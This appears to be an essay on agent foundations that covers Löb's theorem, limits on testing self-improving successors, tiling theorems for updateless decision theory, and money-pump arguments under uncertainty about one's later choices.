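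Their agents act only on what they can prove, which creates a problem because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. By this theorem, a proof system that can prove "if this system proves S, then S is true" can also prove S. The theorem holds for any system, consistent or not, that can express enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs.

Write □S for "the system proves S". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists three conditions behind the theorem. If the system proves S, it also proves □S. It can prove that its proofs combine in the usual way, so that □(S → R) and □S give □R. And it can prove that □S implies □□S. The derivation also uses a sentence that refers to itself:

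1. Suppose the system proves □S → S.
2. Construct a sentence R that is provably equivalent to "□R → S". In effect, R says that if R is provable, then S is true.
3. Since R implies □R → S, the first two conditions let the system prove that □R implies □□R → □S.
4. By the third condition, □R implies □□R. So □R implies □S.
5. By step 1, □S implies S. So the system has now proved □R → S, which is equivalent to R.
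6. Having proved R, the system also proves □R. Together with □R → S, this gives S.

Suppose an agent wants to achieve a goal G and will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor will achieve G. The successor uses the same proof system and will do an act b only if it finds a proof of "if I do b, G will be achieved". The agent doesn't know which act the successor will choose, so it tries to argue that the successor will have proved that its act achieves G, and that whatever the successor proves is true.

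The last step requires the maker to prove, for every act b that the successor might consider, that if the system proves b safe, then b is safe. By Löb's theorem, the system would then prove all of those acts safe, including the harmful ones, so every act would pass the successor's test. If the successor did something harmful, the system would have proved a falsehood. A system that proves only truths therefore can't support the maker's reasoning unless it can already prove each act safe without relying on the successor.

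The maker could approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system, because a strong system can often prove that a weaker one makes no mistakes. But that successor would need a still weaker system for the agent it builds, and so on. The problem also arises for an agent that only wants to keep its code unchanged. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an agent considering a change to its code can't even affirm that its reasoning before the change is sound.

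That paper proposes letting the second agent think but not act, so that the first needs to accept only particular conclusions. For an agent that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change. The restriction makes the successor easier to trust, but the maker loses some of the benefit it wanted from a successor that could act alone.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* finds the same difficulty in several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences. It offers two weaker logics that avoid the inconsistency. An agent can also stop requiring proof and rely on estimates that new arguments can overturn, which *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers. A reasoner shown that a good argument for a claim exists might raise its estimate without seeing the argument, then lower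 it if a contradiction turns up. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to prevent this kind of self-trust.

### Testing candidates one at a time

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that a maker who tests each proposed successor, rather than relying on general trust, cannot have a test that always finishes, accepts every real improvement and rejects everything else. The proof uses a candidate that runs the test on its own code. The candidate performs better than the current agent if the test rejects it and no better if the test accepts it, so the test is wrong in either case.

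Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their result is close to a classical theorem of computability theory. Randomizing the test doesn't help if its chance of error must stay below one third for every candidate. If the maker considers a fixed number of candidates and scores how each performs within a time limit, it can reliably find one with a better score. But a series of changes can raise this time-limited score at every step while making the agent's true performance worse.

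The theorem still allows a maker to use a cautious test that rejects some good successors, as a maker that requires proof already does. Passing a finite set of tests is weaker evidence than a proof. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives an example of two rules that agree on three questions and disagree on a fourth.

### Trust as having no wish to interfere

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to reasoning with probabilities. Demski and colleagues try to turn this into a positive result about agents that maximize expected utility. They say that a chooser at one moment trusts a chooser at another if it wouldn't prefer to modify that chooser, given the opportunity. A property of an agent "tiles" if the agent's earlier selves trust its later selves when the available modifications include ones that would remove the property.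 The definition also covers a separate agent that the first one has built.

Asking whether a property tiles is close to asking whether a rule recommends itself to its successor, except that the maker may be indifferent to some changes. The answer also depends on which modifications are considered, since an agent might not want to make small changes but still want to make a large one. A property rarely tiles alone. If an agent will keep its goals only because it predicts well, we also have to show that it will keep predicting well.

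Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent judges each response by the probabilities it had before observing anything. In one example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being willing to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, so a UDT agent pays even after seeing heads, while causal and evidential decision theorists keep their money.

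The theory has two versions. An agent following UDT 1.1 chooses a complete policy, which specifies a response to every possible observation. An agent following UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, using its original probabilities to estimate how good things would be if it made that response to that observation.

The separate choices can be poorly coordinated. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and then chooses again after hearing that this is its second turn. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. Let r be its probability of pressing red on the other turn. Pressing red then has an expected payoff of $5r and pressing green $10(1 − r), so a UDT 1.0 agent presses red whenever r is above 2/3. It would do better to modify itself so that it always presses green.

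### Three theorems

Demski and colleagues show that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, assuming only that a policy's value depends on the agent's outward behaviour. Under that assumption, a robot that rewires itself does exactly as well as one that pretends to rewire itself and then acts as the rewired robot would. Every self-modifying policy therefore has a counterpart of equal value that involves no self-modification.

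Demski and colleagues don't find this satisfying, because the agent makes a single choice at the start and has no later chooser to trust. Their second theorem, about UDT 1.0, assumes that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent judges each of that policy's acts at least as good as the corresponding act in its own policy. That rules out cases like the red and green buttons. But the agent then trusts itself because of an assumption about its own decisions that they call "bold and unjustifiable".

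The third theorem comes closer to what the Vingean Principle requires. It replaces the earlier assumptions with five others:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | each modification fixes the agent's response to one other observation, and that response isn't itself a modification |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | modifying is worth the same as the matching ordinary act, given that the agent will make the fixed response anyway |
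| Faith in Joint Argmax | the agent expects at least as much from "whichever later act belongs to the best pair" as from the best pair of acts |
| Action Coordination | the agent is certain that the later act that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | the agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 later |

Let V(a, b) be the expected utility of doing a now and b later, and V(a) the expected utility of doing a now and leaving the later choice open. Suppose a modification m looks like the ordinary act a₀ and fixes b₀ as the later response. The proof is a chain:

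1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, V(m) = V(a₀, b₀).
2. This can't exceed the value of the best pair of an ordinary act now and any act later.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects at least that much from some ordinary act now, followed by whichever later act belongs to the best pair.
4. By Action Coordination, that later act is the one that UDT 1.0 would select.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is already certain that it will do what UDT 1.0 selects. So the value in step 3 is just V(a) for some ordinary act a.

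At least one ordinary act is therefore as good as m. The agent has reached this conclusion without knowing what it will do later.

### What takes the place of foresight

A foresighted coffee drinker predicts each later choice. In the third theorem, Knowledge of Decision Procedure replaces that prediction with knowledge of the rule the later chooser will use. Faith in Joint Argmax gives the agent a value for the unknown result, like the 80% in the envelope example. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They admit that the assumption comes close to violating the Vingean Principle, because the agent's estimates must be as good as if it knew its later act.

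An agent can also satisfy Faith in Joint Argmax by overestimating its successor, because all the probabilities in the theorem are the agent's own. A maker that expects $72 from the successor with the envelopes won't interfere, even if the successor finds the money only 20% of the time and earns $18 on average. The theorem gives conditions under which an agent will leave its successor alone, but it doesn't establish that the successor deserves that trust.

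The more important difference between Action Coordination and foresight is that Action Coordination assumes the two choices don't conflict. Foresight can reveal a conflict, as when the coffee drinker discovers that they would accept an offer they now want to refuse. A theorem that assumes Action Coordination therefore can't help an agent find out whether its successor will work against it.

### Successors that have thought for longer

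UDT helps avoid conflict between earlier and later choosers because both judge by the original probabilities. Relying on those probabilities is less attractive if the successor reasons better than its maker. An agent that hasn't had time to think may start with almost arbitrary beliefs about mathematics, and a successor that has worked out the answers shouldn't have to act on its maker's first guesses.

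Demski and colleagues think the successor should use what it has learned unless there is a reason not to. They change the coin example so that the coin may be biased and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor predicts only what the agent would do after seeing those tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the probability of heads, h, and pay if 100(1 − h) is more than 10h, which means h is below 10/11. If the reward instead depends on what the agent would do across all the practice results it might have seen, the agent should ignore the tosses it saw and treat the coin as fair.

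They would like an agent to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way. They start from logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or disproved them. It requires only that nobody can easily exploit the agent's beliefs, given limits on computing. But they don't yet have a satisfactory version of UDT for such an agent, and they describe even their finished theorems as sketches.

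An unsigned working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken the proof's strongest assumption. If the agent underestimates the best pair by at most ε, that error does not grow in the rest of the proof, so the agent prefers a modification by at most ε. The errors of Tětek and colleagues' self-modifying agents, by contrast, can grow over time. The note also argues that an agent that keeps learning can make its average error approach zero.

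By Fine-Grained Fairness, an agent can learn what a modification is worth without making an irreversible change, provided that the environment has a suitable structure or the agent commits to trying every combination of ordinary acts repeatedly. An agent that builds only one successor cannot learn by repetition. The note also leaves open what happens when the successor has its own learning process, as a newly built agent probably would. In *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), Demski mentions Scott Garrabrant's idea of improving the theorems by letting different instances of a UDT agent communicate.

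### How much foresight a money pump needs

The coffee drinker pays for A⁻ because refusing would lead to B. If they aren't sure what they would do later, refusing might also lead to A or C, both of which they prefer to A⁻. Their preferences among the coffees don't determine how they should compare A⁻ with this gamble, and no utility function can represent cyclic preferences. Without a further assumption about gambles, the argument works only if the drinker is practically certain of their later choices.

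Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer needs to know much less. On Monday he may have no idea which box he would buy on Tuesday, but he pays to cancel the offer because he expects to lose money on average whichever one he buys.

We can use Gallow's Utility Cycle to work out how uncertainty affects the actualist and self-conditional rules, which Demski and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose the chooser has box B and can pay a fee f to keep it. If she refuses, a successor will decide which box she gets. Let x be her probability that the successor would pick A and y her probability that it would pick C. Otherwise it would keep B. We assume that the predictor is 80% reliable about the final box, whoever picks it, and that if she pays, the prediction gives her no evidence about what the successor would have done.

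| Standpoint | Value of paying to keep B | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Having paid | −f | 70(y − x) |
| Having refused | 70(x − y) − f | 0 |

In both rows, paying is better by 70(x − y) − f, so both rules require her to pay any fee below 70(x − y). If she is certain that the successor would pick A, she will pay anything up to $70. If she thinks there is a 70% chance of A and a 20% chance of C, she will still pay up to $35, although the final box is worth $0 on average whoever picks it. Uncertainty reduces the loss but removes it only if she thinks C is at least as likely as A.

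A chooser may be certain which rule its successor follows and still be unable to predict its act. Suppose the successor will face the Nice Demon, which pays 1 if it correctly predicts the first act and 2 if it correctly predicts the second. A successor that follows causal decision theory takes the first act if it starts out more than 2/3 confident that it will. To predict the act, the chooser therefore has to know both the successor's rule and how confident the successor initially is about what it will do.

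Under the bare self-conditional rule, the successor may take either act. If the maker assigns probability q to the second act, leaving the choice open is worth 1 + q. Before the demon makes its prediction, the maker will pay up to 1 − q to build a successor that is sure to take the second act. The maker could also give the successor Schwarz's stricter rule, which selects the second act whatever the successor expects itself to do.
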